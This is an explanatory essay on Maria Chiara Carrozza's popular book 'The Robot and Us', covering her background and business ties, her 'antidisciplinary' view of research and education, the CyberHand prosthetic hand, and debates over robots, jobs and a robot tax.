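# Maria Chiara Carrozza's "The Robot and Us" and its antidisciplinary view of robotics

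## The book, its author and the robots it describes

Robotics is the branch of engineering that builds machines able to sense their surroundings and act on them. In the 66-page *The Robot and Us*, Carrozza (2018) introduces the field to people without technical training and follows robots from the factory into hospitals, homes and the human body. Maria Chiara Carrozza is an Italian bioengineer (an engineer who works on living bodies and devices for them) and a former minister of education. In the subtitle, she calls her perspective "antidisciplinary", meaning that it approaches problems without regard to the borders between academic fields.

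The Bologna publisher Il Mulino published the Italian original, *I robot e noi*, in 2017 with AREL, a research body in Rome. Springer released the English version as an e-book on 31 July 2018 and as a paperback on 11 August 2018, but its copyright year is 2019, so some references date it to 2018 and others to 2019.

Both editions are for lay readers. Springer describes the audience as educated but not specialist. In *Recensione a "I robot e noi"*, a review of the Italian edition, the philosopher Fabio Fossa (2018) quotes Carrozza as writing for people who want to understand robotics better, with or without scientific training. She thinks films, novels and comics have shown robots so often that everyone knows, or believes they know, what a robot is, and that this familiarity makes the real science harder to explain.

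Springer nevertheless published the English edition as volume 20 of *Biosystems & Biorobotics*, a series mainly for engineers interested in biology and medicine that includes monographs, conference proceedings and doctoral theses. A curious lawyer or schoolteacher is unlikely to come across it there.

### From lecture course to book

In the preface to *The Robot and Us*, Carrozza traces the book to lessons she gave in 2016 at the School of Politics (Scuola di Politiche) in Rome. She had left the government in February 2014 and returned to her seat in parliament. In what she calls a very difficult phase of life, she began rebuilding her research while staying in politics. She likens her time as a minister to a sabbatical that let her return to study with some distance. When she resumed reading, she found an "explosion" of writing about robots, much of it outside the scientific journals, in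 economics, journalism, education and science fiction. She concluded that the world had changed profoundly in just two years.

That is a large conclusion to draw from one person's return to the literature. Someone who leaves a field and then catches up all at once may see a jump where colleagues who stayed saw fairly steady progress. More writing about robots also doesn't necessarily mean that robots can do more. Carrozza seems to have had this difference in mind, since she says she spent 2014 to 2016 trying to understand the real effects of the change more than the theoretical or potential ones.

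### The author and her interests

Carrozza took a degree in physics at the University of Pisa in 1990 and a doctorate in engineering four years later at the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna, a small public university in the same city. In *On the way to robotics*, the book's second chapter, Carrozza (2019) says she has no formal background in robotics. She learned in laboratories, in a "middle world" between microengineering, robotics and biomedical engineering, and she credits that experience for her dislike of disciplinary borders. At about 35 she turned from very small robots and sensors to rehabilitation. In September 2020 she told three sociologists, Cipriani, Nocenzi and Sannella, in *Intervista sulla robotica a Maria Chiara Carrozza*, that she made the change because she wanted to be useful to the most fragile people, by building devices that would help them walk again or handle objects.

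Carrozza was rector of Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna from 2007 to 2013 and minister of education, universities and research from April 2013 to February 2014. She was also a member of parliament from 2013 to 2018, including when the book's Italian edition came out. From 2021 to 2025 she was president of the National Research Council, Italy's largest public research body. She is now a professor at the University of Milano-Bicocca, according to Sant'Anna's *Quanto vale* (2026), the notice for a talk in Pisa that May.

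She specialises in biorobotics, in which researchers study living bodies to build robots and also build robots to understand or assist living bodies. In the 2020 interview she described three pillars: researchers first model something in nature, such as the way an octopus grips with a tentacle or a cricket jumps, then reproduce the principle in a machine, and then turn the result into something society can use. She said that an engineer builds a robotic dog to understand four-legged walking, and that somebody might make a toy or a companion out of it only afterwards.

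This background influences her idea of robots in general. Fossa quotes her as writing that developing a robot is like building oneself an alias, because even a robot without a human or animal shape takes on features that make it comparable to a biological system. That description fits an octopus-inspired gripper better than a welding arm on a car assembly line.

Carrozza also had a commercial interest in the field. Comau (2017) names her as a founding partner of IUVO, a company that makes exoskeletons (wearable frames that support or strengthen the limbs). IUVO grew out of Sant'Anna's wearable robotics laboratory. According to Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna's *IUVO Wearable Technology, Uplifted Life*, Nicola Vitiello and colleagues from the laboratory founded the company in January 2015. Comau, an Italian maker of factory automation, and Össur, an Icelandic maker of prostheses and braces, together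 took a majority of the shares in 2017.

In Comau's announcement of 2 October 2017, Carrozza said that the founders had wanted to help "revolutionize the society by fostering a large adoption of service robotic technologies". She added that a new industrial revolution was already starting, which she treats as an open question in the book's first chapter. The announcement came about five weeks before the Rome presentation of the Italian edition. Carrozza co-founded a firm that needs wearable robots to spread, so she has a commercial interest in her prediction that they will, though this doesn't make her wrong about exoskeletons.

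Her seat on the board of Piaggio, the scooter maker, has less to do with the book's subject. Piaggio Group's governance report for 2017 lists her as an independent director since April 2015, elected from the majority shareholder's slate. She hid neither role, and Springer's biography of her mentions both.

A third tie is to the Springer series itself, where Carrozza is one of the 19 editorial board members. The series editor, Eugenio Guglielmelli of the Campus Bio-Medico University of Rome, had edited a 2016 volume on bioengineering and active ageing with her, and his university promoted the 2017 presentation of the Italian edition. Academic publishing often works through such connections, and this one probably explains how a popular book ended up in a specialist series. It also makes the book's place in the series weak evidence that anyone independent of her had checked the argument.

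### The five chapters

The chapters gradually bring the robot closer to the reader's body. In the first, "Are We Going Through a Real Revolution?", Carrozza reviews earlier industrial revolutions to judge whether the present changes are a new one or a late stage of the automation that began in the late 1970s. In the second, "On the Way to Robotics", she follows the technology through its applications, drawing partly on her own studies and leaving aside the robot's literary history. The third, "The Socialization of Robotics", covers machines that work outside the factory, whether inside a patient during surgery, on other planets, under the sea or in nuclear plants.

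Carrozza opens the fourth chapter, "Our Friend the Robot", with a scene that comes to her whenever she thinks about the future of robotics. A woman in a comfortable home is mixing a cake for dinner. Carrozza's grandmother would have used a recipe book, her mother a television programme, and her daughter a phone app, but this woman is talking to a one-eyed robotic lamp on the table. The lamp turns its head to follow her hands, measures the quantities, and corrects her or suggests what to do next. It praises her, and gently scolds her if she dirties too many utensils. According to Fossa, Carrozza then discusses home automation, robots for entertainment (including sex robots) and robots for teaching, and considers the legal and moral side of each.

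The woman does all of the mixing, while the lamp offers advice, attention and a bit of company. This is very different from the usual picture of a household robot as a mechanical servant. It is arguably a more modest engineering goal, since Carrozza's lamp needs a camera, a voice and some knowledge of baking but no hands. It also requires more of the woman, who has to accept the lamp's scolding.

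The fifth chapter, "The Robot Inside Us", is about robots connected to the human body. Carrozza draws on her years of work on an artificial hand. She also discusses exoskeletons and neuroprostheses, which are devices that connect to the nervous system to replace or restore a lost function.

### Kinds of robot, and what autonomy means

The book describes four kinds of robot. An industrial robot, such as an arm that assembles parts, automates a factory task to make the production line more productive. A service robot works outside the factory. Carrozza says its purpose is to extend what human hands can do in places that are dangerous or hard to reach, and a typical example is a machine that an operator steers through a nuclear plant. A social robot interacts with people in homes, schools or care settings, as the lamp does in the kitchen. A wearable robot is worn on the body, like a powered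 exoskeleton that helps a patient walk.

The borders between these kinds are loose. Fossa, summarising the first chapter, divides robotics into two main areas, industrial and "social or service". Alfonso Molina, a professor of technology strategy, listed service, social and wearable robotics separately when he spoke at the Rome presentation. Fondazione Mondo Digitale's *Robots and Us* reproduces his address.

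Exoskeletons show why no classification of robots is quite tidy. In 2020 Carrozza mentioned one from Sant'Anna, already on sale, that offsets the pull of gravity on the arms of manufacturing workers. It was very likely part of the MATE family, whose development IUVO led, according to Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna's *IUVO srl*. Such a device is a wearable robot, but it is used on the factory floor, and it helps the worker with a task instead of automating it. The first two kinds in Carrozza's list depend on where a robot works and the last two on how it relates to a person, so one machine can easily belong to more than one kind.

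Autonomy needs more care because readers understand the word differently. In the definition that Fossa quotes from the Italian edition, a robot is autonomous when it can carry out a task by itself, adapting to changes in its surroundings in a way that suits the task. "By itself" more or less repeats "autonomous", so the definition depends on the part about adapting. A vacuum cleaner that finds its way round a chair somebody has just moved therefore has some autonomy, while an arm that welds the same seam all day, and would repeat the same motions even if the next car didn't arrive, has very little.

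Autonomy of this sort comes in degrees. In another passage that Fossa quotes, Carrozza writes of tools with differing degrees of intelligence and autonomy that carry out human intentions. This autonomy is also relative to a task that somebody else has set, so the robot need not choose or understand its goals. Philosophers usually mean something much stronger by autonomy, closer to governing oneself, and a reader who comes to the book from ethics could read more into "autonomous robot" than Carrozza meant.

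Her definition does not quite fit her account of service robots, whose aim she describes as teleoperation, or control by a person at a distance. A robot that works outside a factory is not necessarily more autonomous. One that follows a surgeon's hands movement by movement hardly adapts on its own, however advanced it is, while a robotic lawn mower that works unattended adapts a fair amount.

### The "socialization" of robotics

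Carrozza calls the spread of robots from factories into daily life the "socialization" of robotics. Factories still use robots, but she points out that robots now also work in other places, among people who did not train to use them.

Carrozza's examples changed over time. In the abstract of the third chapter, she lists surgery, space, the seabed, minefields and nuclear plants. These robots have left the factory, but they can hardly be said to have entered society, since few people go to most of these places. By the September 2020 interview, she was talking about machines already on sale that vacuum the house, cut the grass and clean swimming pools. These fit the description far better, as does her imaginary kitchen lamp.

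Carrozza told Cipriani and colleagues that she had been the last customer in a swimming pool the day before when the attendant dropped a cleaning robot into the water. The attendant used to clean the pool by hand with a net and now supervised the robot, and the change had become so ordinary that nobody needed special skills to manage it. She attributed much of this to "plug and play" design, which lets people use a machine without setting it up first. She thought a sociologist could hardly find a more interesting subject than the effects of having such a robot at home, and that the social sciences have a great deal to study once robotics becomes a consumer product.

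## What "antidisciplinary" means, and the reform of education

In interdisciplinary work, a biologist and an engineer share a project but each keeps working within their own field. Antidisciplinary work starts from a problem and disregards the borders between fields. The two can look identical from outside, since both put a biologist and an engineer in the same laboratory, and Carrozza herself sometimes moves between them.

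The word "antidisciplinary" was in use at the Media Lab, a research laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), some years before Carrozza's book. Joi Ito, who became the lab's director in 2011, first saw it in an advertisement for a new professor. In a blog post of October 2014, Ito described a discipline as a field with its own words, frameworks and methods, and an antidisciplinary project as something entirely new rather than a sum of disciplines. He pictured science as a huge sheet of paper on which the disciplines are small black dots and antidisciplinary work takes place in the white space between them. He also borrowed a joke from the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, who compared studying non-linear physics to studying "non-elephant animals". For Ito, most of what there is to study lies outside the established fields, just as most animals aren't elephants.

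Ito's complaint is partly about careers. Influential members of a field review everyone else's work, so researchers learn to impress a few experts and avoid unusual projects. Work in the white space between disciplines attracts little money, and universities rarely give a permanent post to someone who isn't based in one discipline. He also thought that specialists sometimes fail to notice they are studying the same problem because their vocabularies differ so much. A colleague later objected that disciplines are more like broad swaths than the dots Ito describes, and that many of the most cited papers come from the spaces between them. If so, academia already rewards this kind of work, at least with citations, more than Ito suggests.

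He wrote that "we will still need" disciplines. In a Big Think recording, a speaker from the Media Lab called antidisciplinarity more aggressive than cooperation between departments, because it rejects the idea that anyone should focus on a particular discipline. But the speaker also wanted the lab's researchers to learn each area deeply enough to connect with its experts.

In the preface to *The Robot and Us*, Carrozza writes of a drive toward "interdisciplinarity, or rather, antidisciplinarity". She names no source for the term there, so it is unclear whether the book draws on Ito, but she and Ito have a lot in common. Ito's main example is a centre for bionics, which is close to Carrozza's field, and both judge research by whether it reaches people. Nicholas Negroponte, a co-founder of the Media Lab, had turned the academic warning "publish or perish" into "demo or die", and Ito changed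 that to "deploy or die". Carrozza counts usefulness to society as a pillar of biorobotics.

Ito was looking for misfits, and told people to come to the Media Lab only if they could do their work nowhere else. Carrozza's argument is about finding solutions, and it doesn't depend on whether misfits or conventional professors find them. Fossa takes her term "antidisciplinary" to cover both what robotics draws from physics, biology, mechatronics and computer science and the need to involve the humanities.

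### The argument of the preface

Carrozza begins with the public and politicians, who ask scientists to deal with humanity's urgent problems. She says these problems require skills from several scientific areas, and the solutions "are never confined to a single discipline". In her view, scientists from different sectors must therefore federate, by which she means collaborate in programmes that span more than one area.

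"Never" is too strong, but Carrozza doesn't need it. If most large problems cross fields, most large programmes should too. This conclusion doesn't go as far as the "antidisciplinary" in her title, however. A ministry that puts an epidemiologist, an economist and an engineer on one committee has federated their fields, but each of them can still work within their own. To argue for antidisciplinarity, she would also need the premise that the division into fields keeps people from seeing the problem properly. Ito supplies such a premise in his remark about vocabularies. Carrozza trained in a "middle world" between fields and may have thought it too obvious to state.

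She argues almost the opposite about teaching. Her father, a scholar of agricultural law, wrote a book for students to help establish his subject as an autonomous discipline. From him she learned that "the mark of science is in its teaching". Without a manual that sets out knowledge systematically, she writes, nobody can train students or build a discipline in which a scientific community can develop. She says training must be thorough, and uses Hegel's phrase, the "fatigue of the concept", for the effort it takes. She even says that biorobotics needs the same systematic work to become well established, which in Ito's picture means drawing a new black dot in the white space.

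Any field that grows up between disciplines and succeeds probably ends up with its own textbooks, journals and borders. *Scientific research across and beyond disciplines* (2019) describes two trends in research, one towards specialisation, with ever more disciplines and subfields, and the other towards cooperation. In biorobotics, cooperation between disciplines produced another specialty.

Even people who want to cross the borders between disciplines tend to defend specialisation. In *Scienze e scienza*, a talk on going beyond the boundaries between sciences, the archaeologist Frangipane (2023) calls specialisation positive and indispensable, partly because every field has more and more data to handle. This is a serious objection to taking "antidisciplinary" literally, because someone who disregards the border between two disciplines still has to learn a growing amount of material from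 the other one.

### Should education be antidisciplinary?

In the Italian edition, Carrozza writes that the most important reform in education today concerns antidisciplinarity itself. She wants more freedom in teaching and more boldness in moving beyond one's own field, above all in research and in the organisation of knowledge. The reform matters all the more to her because she fears that unprepared workers will have to compete with robots. Mirta Michilli, who directs the Fondazione Mondo Digitale, a Rome foundation that promotes digital education, quotes the passage in *La robotica per una Scuola "indisciplinata", quindi migliore* (2018). The English version, in the foundation's *Disrupting School*, replaces "antidisciplinarity" with "disruption". This loses the point, since one can disrupt a school without changing the borders between its subjects.

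Carrozza's claim that antidisciplinarity is the chief reform of education seems to contradict the preface, where she says that teaching pushes towards systematic disciplines. The words "above all in research" partly resolve this. Italian universities recruit professors by officially defined scientific sectors, and Carrozza may mostly want a physicist to be free to move into biomedical engineering, as she did. But she also wants "more freedom in teaching", which is hard to reconcile with the thorough, textbook-based training she asks for in the preface.

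She largely settled this in September 2020, when she told the sociologists Cipriani and colleagues that people can see problems without disciplinary barriers, which she calls antidisciplinary, but need competence to solve them. She said that working across fields means being very rigorous and not straying into another field to tell its specialists what to do. For "straying" she used the Italian verb *sconfinare*, which she had used approvingly in the book three years earlier. She gave her own job as an example. She was then scientific director of the Fondazione Don Gnocchi and, she said, the only such director who was not a doctor. She could steer research there but could not step into a neurologist's work.

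The formula works well for research, but it limits antidisciplinarity to the stage at which people decide what the problem is. Everything after that is ordinary interdisciplinary work. This is a much smaller claim than the book's subtitle suggests, and probably a more accurate one.

Seeing across disciplinary borders is also difficult. Roberto Cipriani asked Carrozza whether she had heard of Massimo Negrotti, who had worked on robotics and AI in Urbino for decades. She had not, and Cipriani blamed an academic system that does not encourage contact between fields. Carrozza then described a huge conference with an American robot maker, where a Harvard professor of medieval history spoke as the invited "creative". The organisers treated him like a prophet, but she found his talk fairly banal. She concluded that Italy has medievalists who could do better, but nobody listens to them. One could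 equally conclude that outsiders sometimes don't know enough about a field to offer useful views on it.

School pupils have no specialist competence yet, so the formula leaves open the hard question of whether to teach them the mathematics first and the shared problem later, or to use the problem to motivate the mathematics. In the interview Carrozza leaned towards the subject, saying she had always favoured very rigorous training in one's own discipline. She said that a mathematics teacher must have studied mathematics well, and that she herself struggles to teach what she does not know well. She had noticed that engineering students who'd had excellent school teachers of mathematics and physics passed their exams easily.

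### How an artificial hand picks up an object

Michilli recommends the book's pages on "pick and lift", the task of making an artificial hand grasp an object and raise it. They describe a continuous collaboration that people with different skills join as the problem requires. Readers can follow the steps of this work in papers from Carrozza's group.

The problem to be solved comes from patients. *Design of a cybernetic hand for perception and action* (Carrozza, Cappiello and colleagues, 2006) cites surveys in which 30 to 50% of people who have lost a hand or arm do not use their artificial hand regularly, mainly because it does too little, looks poor and is hard to control. The leading commercial hand of the time already had a strong grip but could make only one movement, so more strength would hardly have helped.

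Neurophysiology (the study of how the nervous system works) comes next, because an engineer needs to know what the task consists of. A person can lift a cup without first working out its weight. After the fingers touch the cup, grip and lifting force increase together until it leaves the table. The person feels the cup lift off and can stop increasing the force. So the events to detect are contact and lift-off. Humans need almost a decade of practice to do this with an adult's coordination.

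The team learned from biomechanics how much of the hand they could leave out. A human hand has 22 degrees of freedom, or independent ways for its joints to move, but muscles and tendons couple many of them, and a small set of grasps covers more than 80% of daily use. The mechanical engineers could therefore drive the CyberHand prototype's 16 degrees of freedom with six motors. One cable bends each finger. When the segment nearest the palm meets an object and stops, the cable keeps pulling and bends the remaining segments, so the finger wraps around the object without further commands from the wearer.

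In *Bio-inspired sensorization of a biomechatronic robot hand for the grasp-and-lift tasks*, Edin, Ascari and colleagues (2008) built a contact sensor for the surface of the fingers and a force sensor for the fingertips. They designed both to detect events such as contact and lift-off, rather than to copy the receptors in human skin. The CyberHand had 53 sensors, compared with about 17,000 in a natural hand, so knowing which events mattered helped a great deal in choosing sensors.

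Control engineering coordinates the parts. The wearer selects a type of grasp and a level of force. The hand takes up the right shape while its motors control position. As the fingers close, the motors switch to controlling force and tighten the grip until the total force reaches the chosen level. If one finger closes on nothing, the controller distributes that finger's share of the force among the others.

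The last step is a connection to the wearer's nerves. This was the group's ultimate aim, but at the time such a connection could carry only a few signals. After surgeons reattach a severed hand, the patient has far more muscles and sensors than any artificial hand could offer. Yet the hand still works very poorly unless the patient is in their early teens or younger, apparently because older patients struggle to reinterpret the signals. From this surgical finding, Carrozza and colleagues concluded that they should keep the number of channels small, and they gave the wearer a few ready-made grasps. An engineer working alone might well have added sensors instead.

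In tests, people controlling the CyberHand achieved a stable grasp in 96% of trials, and the hand recovered within half a second from loads that could have dislodged the object. Precise pinching remained difficult, and objects could still slip because the system took about 50 milliseconds to react.

A later model had four motors, weighed 530 grams and could hold a 10-kilogram suitcase. Cipriani, Controzzi and Carrozza (2011), in *The SmartHand transradial prosthesis*, based its requirements partly on interviews with amputees. (Cipriani here is the engineer Christian Cipriani, not the sociologist.) They write that such a hand needs "tight collaboration between engineers, neuroscientists, medical doctors and patients".

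These steps are ordered by what each field needs to know from the others, but in practice the CyberHand team designed the mechanism, sensors and control system at the same time.

Michilli thinks this goes beyond interdisciplinarity, which for her only creates links between fields, because here people work together on a shared project. But Ito defines interdisciplinary work as people from different disciplines working together, and the CyberHand team fits that definition. Its physiologist belonged to a physiology department in Sweden, and most of its engineers to a laboratory near Pisa. The antidisciplinary part came earlier, when the team decided that they had to model the hand as part of a body and its nervous system, not as a machine in its own right. So the example supports Carrozza's cautious formula of 2020 better than it supports the book's call for boldness.

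### Robotics in schools

Michilli applies the idea to schools using the philosopher Karl Popper's view, in *Conjectures and Refutations*, that we study problems, not subjects. In her paraphrase, he goes further and says that disciplines harm students by misleading them. Carrozza's preface gives a good reason to resist that stronger claim. Beginners still need subjects in order to learn anything, even though real problems can cross all of them.

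Michilli wants young people to be more "undisciplined", a pun by which she means better prepared, more aware and more passionate. She writes that when a school introduces robotics, teachers talk to each other more, and pupils from different tracks work together and come back to the laboratory after hours. Her article appeared two days after the 2018 RomeCup, her foundation's robotics event. At the event, secondary-school pupils worked with university students and researchers on problems such as an automated home for an old person living alone and new controls for motorised wheelchairs.

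These sound like good projects, but one would expect to find good projects at an event for enthusiasts. Michilli's foundation runs robotics laboratories for schools, and Carrozza spoke at RomeCup the following year, so Michilli has a stake in the subject and her reading of the book is a friendly one. Michilli also doesn't compare these classes with others that did similar projects without robots, so the improvements she describes might come from the projects, the extra hours or the keen teachers rather than the robots.

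The Swiss university SUPSI shares her hopes. Its page *Lucio Negrini*, about a professor of educational technology, says that robotics tools let pupils develop computational thinking, creativity and collaboration while linking different disciplines, and that the university's courses now start from nursery school.

Introducing a robot into ordinary classrooms proved messier in a recent study. For *Una Sociologia Digitale Critica Della Robotica in Educazione*, a 2025–26 doctoral thesis at the University of Naples Federico II, Parola followed a "classmate" robot from its design into four Italian classes: two final-year classes at scientific high schools, one class at a technical institute and one at a lower secondary school. An educational technology company had designed the robot with schools and sociologists. Its introduction was never linear, and teachers, pupils and researchers negotiated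 different uses for it in each class. One of the final-year classes, for instance, gave it a part in a debate.

Parola also found that the robot's software platform had a stated vision of creative, independent learning, yet treated knowledge as small computable units to break up, accumulate and recombine. This is nearly the opposite of looking at a problem as a whole.

The thesis is about how schools adopt a robot, and it can't settle whether robots improve learning. The schools seem to have changed the robotics at least as much as the robotics changed them, which is evidence against the idea that introducing robotics is enough to change a school.

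Carrozza's standard of proof is stricter than Michilli's. She told Cipriani and colleagues that anyone who wants robotic tools to spread should measure whether they bring improvements. For a walking aid, this means checking whether the patient walks better or uses less energy. Evaluating a child's learning also requires assessing motivation, ease of use and enjoyment.

Pupils could enjoy working with a robot without learning to apply the mathematics elsewhere. To test the antidisciplinary claim, researchers would also need to find out whether pupils who learned some mathematics with a robot can use it on an unfamiliar problem in another subject, such as biology, and whether they do so better than pupils who spent the same hours on an ordinary project.

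### Generative AI and the 2026 book

Carrozza returned to education in *Quanto vale la conoscenza* ("What knowledge is worth"), which the Milan publisher Egea released in 2026. The book has five lessons on research. According to Fondazione Pirelli's *The importance of knowledge for a bright future*, the last is about education and training in the age of AI.

In *Artificial intelligence and the future of education*, an extract published by Il Sole 24 Ore, Carrozza expects education to be one of the areas that generative AI (software that produces text, images or music) affects most. Schools could move from tools that answer a student's prompts to AI agents that take over the training, adapt it to the student's goals and results, and eventually replace the tutor.

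Carrozza thinks the decisive moment in judging a student's skill is when the student does an exercise alone and a teacher checks it. Students can now do their homework with AI, so teachers learn much less from checking it. She also thinks the classroom is decisive for character, because students have to demonstrate what they know and test it against others. She wants new methods that turn AI from a shortcut into a way of strengthening skills, and a public debate about the future of education.

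The word "antidisciplinary" does not appear in this extract or in Fondazione Pirelli's summary. Some of the idea remains in her complaint that generative AI's makers first applied it to consumer uses such as writing and images, when they could have given priority to society's large problems. She calls this an ethical choice. Her complaint recalls the opening premise of her 2018 preface.

On schooling, however, she has moved closer to her father's position in that preface. When a machine can do the exercise, the urgent question is whether students still do the slow work of learning a subject at all, and the borders between subjects matter less.

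## Robots, jobs and public policy

How urgently schools need reform depends partly on how fast work is changing. In *Are we going through a real revolution?* (2019), the first chapter of the book, Carrozza finds it hard to say whether a fourth industrial revolution has begun or the third is still ending. She attributes the third to industrial automation, microelectronics and mechatronics (machinery with built-in electronic control). She judges whether a new revolution has begun more by how work is organised and by people's quality of life than by how goods are made.

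These tests are sensible, since a factory can double its output without changing much for the people who live nearby. But they are fairly easy to pass. The washing machine changed both housework and home life, and few people would call it an industrial revolution on its own.

Carrozza sounded surer outside the book. While she was still a deputy, probably in 2017, she told Corcos, a journalist for the political site LabParlamento, that the fourth industrial revolution would certainly change the relation between capital and labour, though nobody yet knew how Italy's labour market would look. In September 2020 she described a "second wave of automation" to Cipriani and colleagues, which could mean either a break with earlier automation or a continuation of it. She gave her best argument for a real break in an interview with Bottos, Danna and Visentin (2021) for *Tra ricerca e innovazione*. She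 said that earlier robots had automated heavy and repetitive movements, but that the central development was now the automation of cognitive tasks once reserved for humans.

For the physical robots of the book's period, the evidence leans towards the end of an earlier technological revolution. In *Automation and Taxation*, Hötte, Theodorakopoulos and Koutroumpis (2022) used country- and industry-level regressions to relate the spread of industrial robots and information technology to employment, incomes, output and tax revenue in 19 European countries, including Italy, from 1995 to 2016. Until 2007, greater use of robots was associated with lower income from both labour and capital. After 2008 this effect disappeared. If a new revolution in robotics had been under way when Carrozza gave her Rome lectures in 2016, one would expect the effect to grow. The financial crisis makes the later results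 harder to interpret, though the economists checked for its influence, and such data can't show whether anyone's life got better.

### Three statements about jobs

Carrozza's statements about robots and jobs in 2017, 2020 and 2021 are not entirely consistent. *The ethical and cultural challenge of robotics* (Università Campus Bio-Medico di Roma, 2017) reports her speech at the Rome presentation of the Italian edition on 9 November 2017. She warned that a society that fails to prepare its students and everyone else will find itself marginalised. Only then, she said, would robots and people be on opposite sides, with people having to compete against robots, and she proposed education as the way to prevent this.

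Research supports part of this. Christie's *Do robots dream of paying taxes?*, a 2021 paper for the Brussels think tank Bruegel, cites a Deloitte study of Britain's shift from routine, low-skill work to more skilled occupations. The shift removed 800,000 jobs and added 3.5 million. People with the right training benefited, as Carrozza would predict.

But the people who lose the old jobs are often not the ones who get the new ones. *Taxing Robots* (De la Feria and Grau Ruiz, 2022), a review of the arguments by two tax lawyers, cites studies that find the losses concentrated in manufacturing, among low-skilled workers and in particular regions. A 55-year-old welder is already competing with robots, and better mathematics teaching at the local school won't change that. Preparation may reduce this competition but is unlikely to prevent it.

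In September 2020 Carrozza told Cipriani and colleagues that robots were no threat "for now" because they performed worse than people. She added that replacing all human labour with robots was not yet technically possible, and that people had felt threatened by machines since the looms of the first industrial revolution.

A robot can take over a job by doing one task well enough and cheaply enough, without matching a person's other abilities. In the 2021 interview, Carrozza herself said that robots handle car frames and other heavy parts much faster than people do and improve the quality of the product. So her premise is true of a person's full range of abilities, but it was already false of many factory tasks when she stated it.

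In 2021 she took a more careful position, telling Bottos and colleagues that it is "superficial" to say robotics simply replaces human labour. A robot can take over some activities, but in collaborative robotics it works with a person in a shared workspace. This can also reduce the risks workers face.

Hötte and colleagues separate three effects of machines on employment. Machines replace people in some tasks (replacement), new tasks and occupations appear (reinstatement), and cheaper production changes prices and incomes, which affects demand (the real income effect). Employment can rise or fall depending on the relative sizes of these effects. Christie cites two studies, from 2019 and 2020, that found net job growth in some sectors that had adopted more robots. De la Feria and Grau Ruiz, however, mention a "superstar effect", in which output moves to firms that spend a smaller share of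 their income on labour. A firm that buys robots might therefore hire more people because it is taking customers from a competitor that is laying people off.

The German car industry is a popular example of robots and jobs growing together. Blitz Quotidiano quotes a critic of European plans to regulate robots, who pointed out that the industry's workforce grew by 13% between 2010 and 2015 while its industrial robots increased by 17%. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the industry was mostly growing and had hardly become more automated. On those figures, the number of robots per worker rose by only about 3.5%.

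The argument that robots assist people also has a gap. If one worker with a robot can do what two workers did before, the robot has assisted one of them and replaced the other. The attendant with the pool-cleaning robot kept his job, but a company with several pools might eventually want fewer attendants.

### Office work and the 2020 premise

In her 2020 talk to the sociologists, Carrozza called robotics physical automation and distinguished it from the cognitive automation that AI adds. She also mentioned bots, algorithms with no body that could already do many tasks earlier software couldn't. Her reassurance that machines perform worse than people has since become least accurate for bots.

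Christie summarises a 2018 study in which the consultancy PwC analysed about 200,000 jobs in 29 countries and forecast three waves of automation. In the early 2020s, algorithms would take over calculation and data analysis, especially in finance. In the later 2020s, automation would extend to clerical support, some decisions, and jobs such as moving goods around a warehouse. Transport and construction would follow in the mid-2030s. PwC expected the early job losses to be mild and the later ones to affect low-skilled workers most.

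The order looks about right, but PwC seems to have underestimated how much skilled work software would be able to do. By late 2026, AI systems write, code and analyse data better than many professionals. Carrozza evidently recognises this, since she expects in her 2026 book that AI agents will eventually replace the tutor. Her premise has probably held up better for physical robots, because they still have to cope with stairs, clutter and people.

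Better machine performance weakens the 2017 advice to train people for skilled work. Such training is a good defence against machines that can do only routine work, but it is much less reliable when they can do skilled work too. It is still unclear how many office jobs will disappear, because employers also care about cost and who is responsible for mistakes, and cheaper work may attract more customers.

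### The robot tax

Microsoft founder Bill Gates made the robot tax famous in a February 2017 interview with the news site Quartz. Samuelson (2017), in *EU Commissioner Says No to Bill Gates' Robot Tax Idea*, quotes his example of a factory worker who does $50,000 worth of work a year and pays income tax on it. Gates argued that if a robot takes over the job, the state should collect a similar amount of tax from the robot. Powers, in *Would Bill Gates's proposed robot tax help workers?*, writes that the tax is meant to slow the spread of automation temporarily and pay for a safety net.

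Politicians had already proposed taxing robots. The Italian news agency AGI (2017) reported that month that the European Parliament had just rejected a proposal by the Luxembourg member Mady Delvaux, and that Benoît Hamon, the Socialist candidate for the French presidency, had included a robot tax in his programme. In June the European commissioner Andrus Ansip said he did not support Gates's idea either.

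Carrozza told Corcos that she opposed "drastic and approximate" solutions such as the robot tax, which she said could only send a negative and self-defeating message. She noted that Italy makes and exports robots and industrial automation, and asked whether the country really wanted to burden its own firms and therefore its workforce.

According to Levi's *Cento eccellenze, dalla chirurgia allo spazio* (2020), Italy's robotics supply chain had 104,000 firms and 429,000 workers, and the country ranked sixth in the world for installed industrial robots, with 69,142 in 2018.

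However, she conflates making robots with using them. Gates wanted to tax a company that replaces workers with robots. If Italy adopted such a tax, its robot manufacturers would lose some sales at home, and Italian firms that use robots would face higher costs than their foreign competitors. But a manufacturer that sells a robot to a German factory would owe nothing, so the exports she mentions are the part of the industry that the tax would affect least. As a co-founder of IUVO, she also had a private reason to dislike the tax.

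The best case for a robot tax supports a smaller measure than Gates proposed. Christie treats "robot tax" as a rallying concept for temporary, targeted levies on profitable firms, including banks and other data-driven businesses that replace people with software. She argues that even when total employment rises, some workers lose out and need retraining or early retirement, and that firms that cut their payrolls also pay less in employer taxes. She would not use the tax to discourage automation, and she would exempt small and innovative firms. She also warns that the levy would not raise enough money to support everyone.

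There is also an efficiency argument. If a state taxes wages heavily and machinery lightly, a firm may replace a worker with a machine that is no better, just to save tax. Hötte and colleagues cite research by Daron Acemoglu and others that finds such a bias in the United States. In most European countries, though, Hötte and colleagues found that effective tax rates on labour and capital had stayed roughly constant over the previous decade, and they saw no sign that tax changes had driven excessive automation. The efficiency argument is therefore weaker for Italy.

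De la Feria and Grau Ruiz oppose the tax. They argue that because a robot is not a legal person, a state can only tax the use of robots, which amounts to an extra tax on companies. Without international coordination, this would make firms in that country less competitive. It would also slow the productivity growth that ageing societies need. They think the hardest problem is defining a robot and measuring the work it has replaced. Route Fifty's *Bill Gates' Idea for a Robot Tax Called 'Extremely Misguided'* (2017) reports a related objection that the economist Lawrence Summers made in March 2017. He saw the tax as a slippery slope because so many other technologies also make work easier.

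Much depends on whether automation really drains public money. Hötte and colleagues write total tax revenue as

T = t_l × wL + t_k × rK + t_y × pQ

where the three terms are taxes on labour income (wages times employment), on capital income and on sales, each with its own rate t. A robot that replaces a worker reduces the first term but may increase the other two. In their data, robots went with lower total revenue from 1995 to 2007 and had no effect after 2008. This counts against the claim that the state will run out of money, at least for the robots in use before 2016. It can't tell us much about AI in offices.

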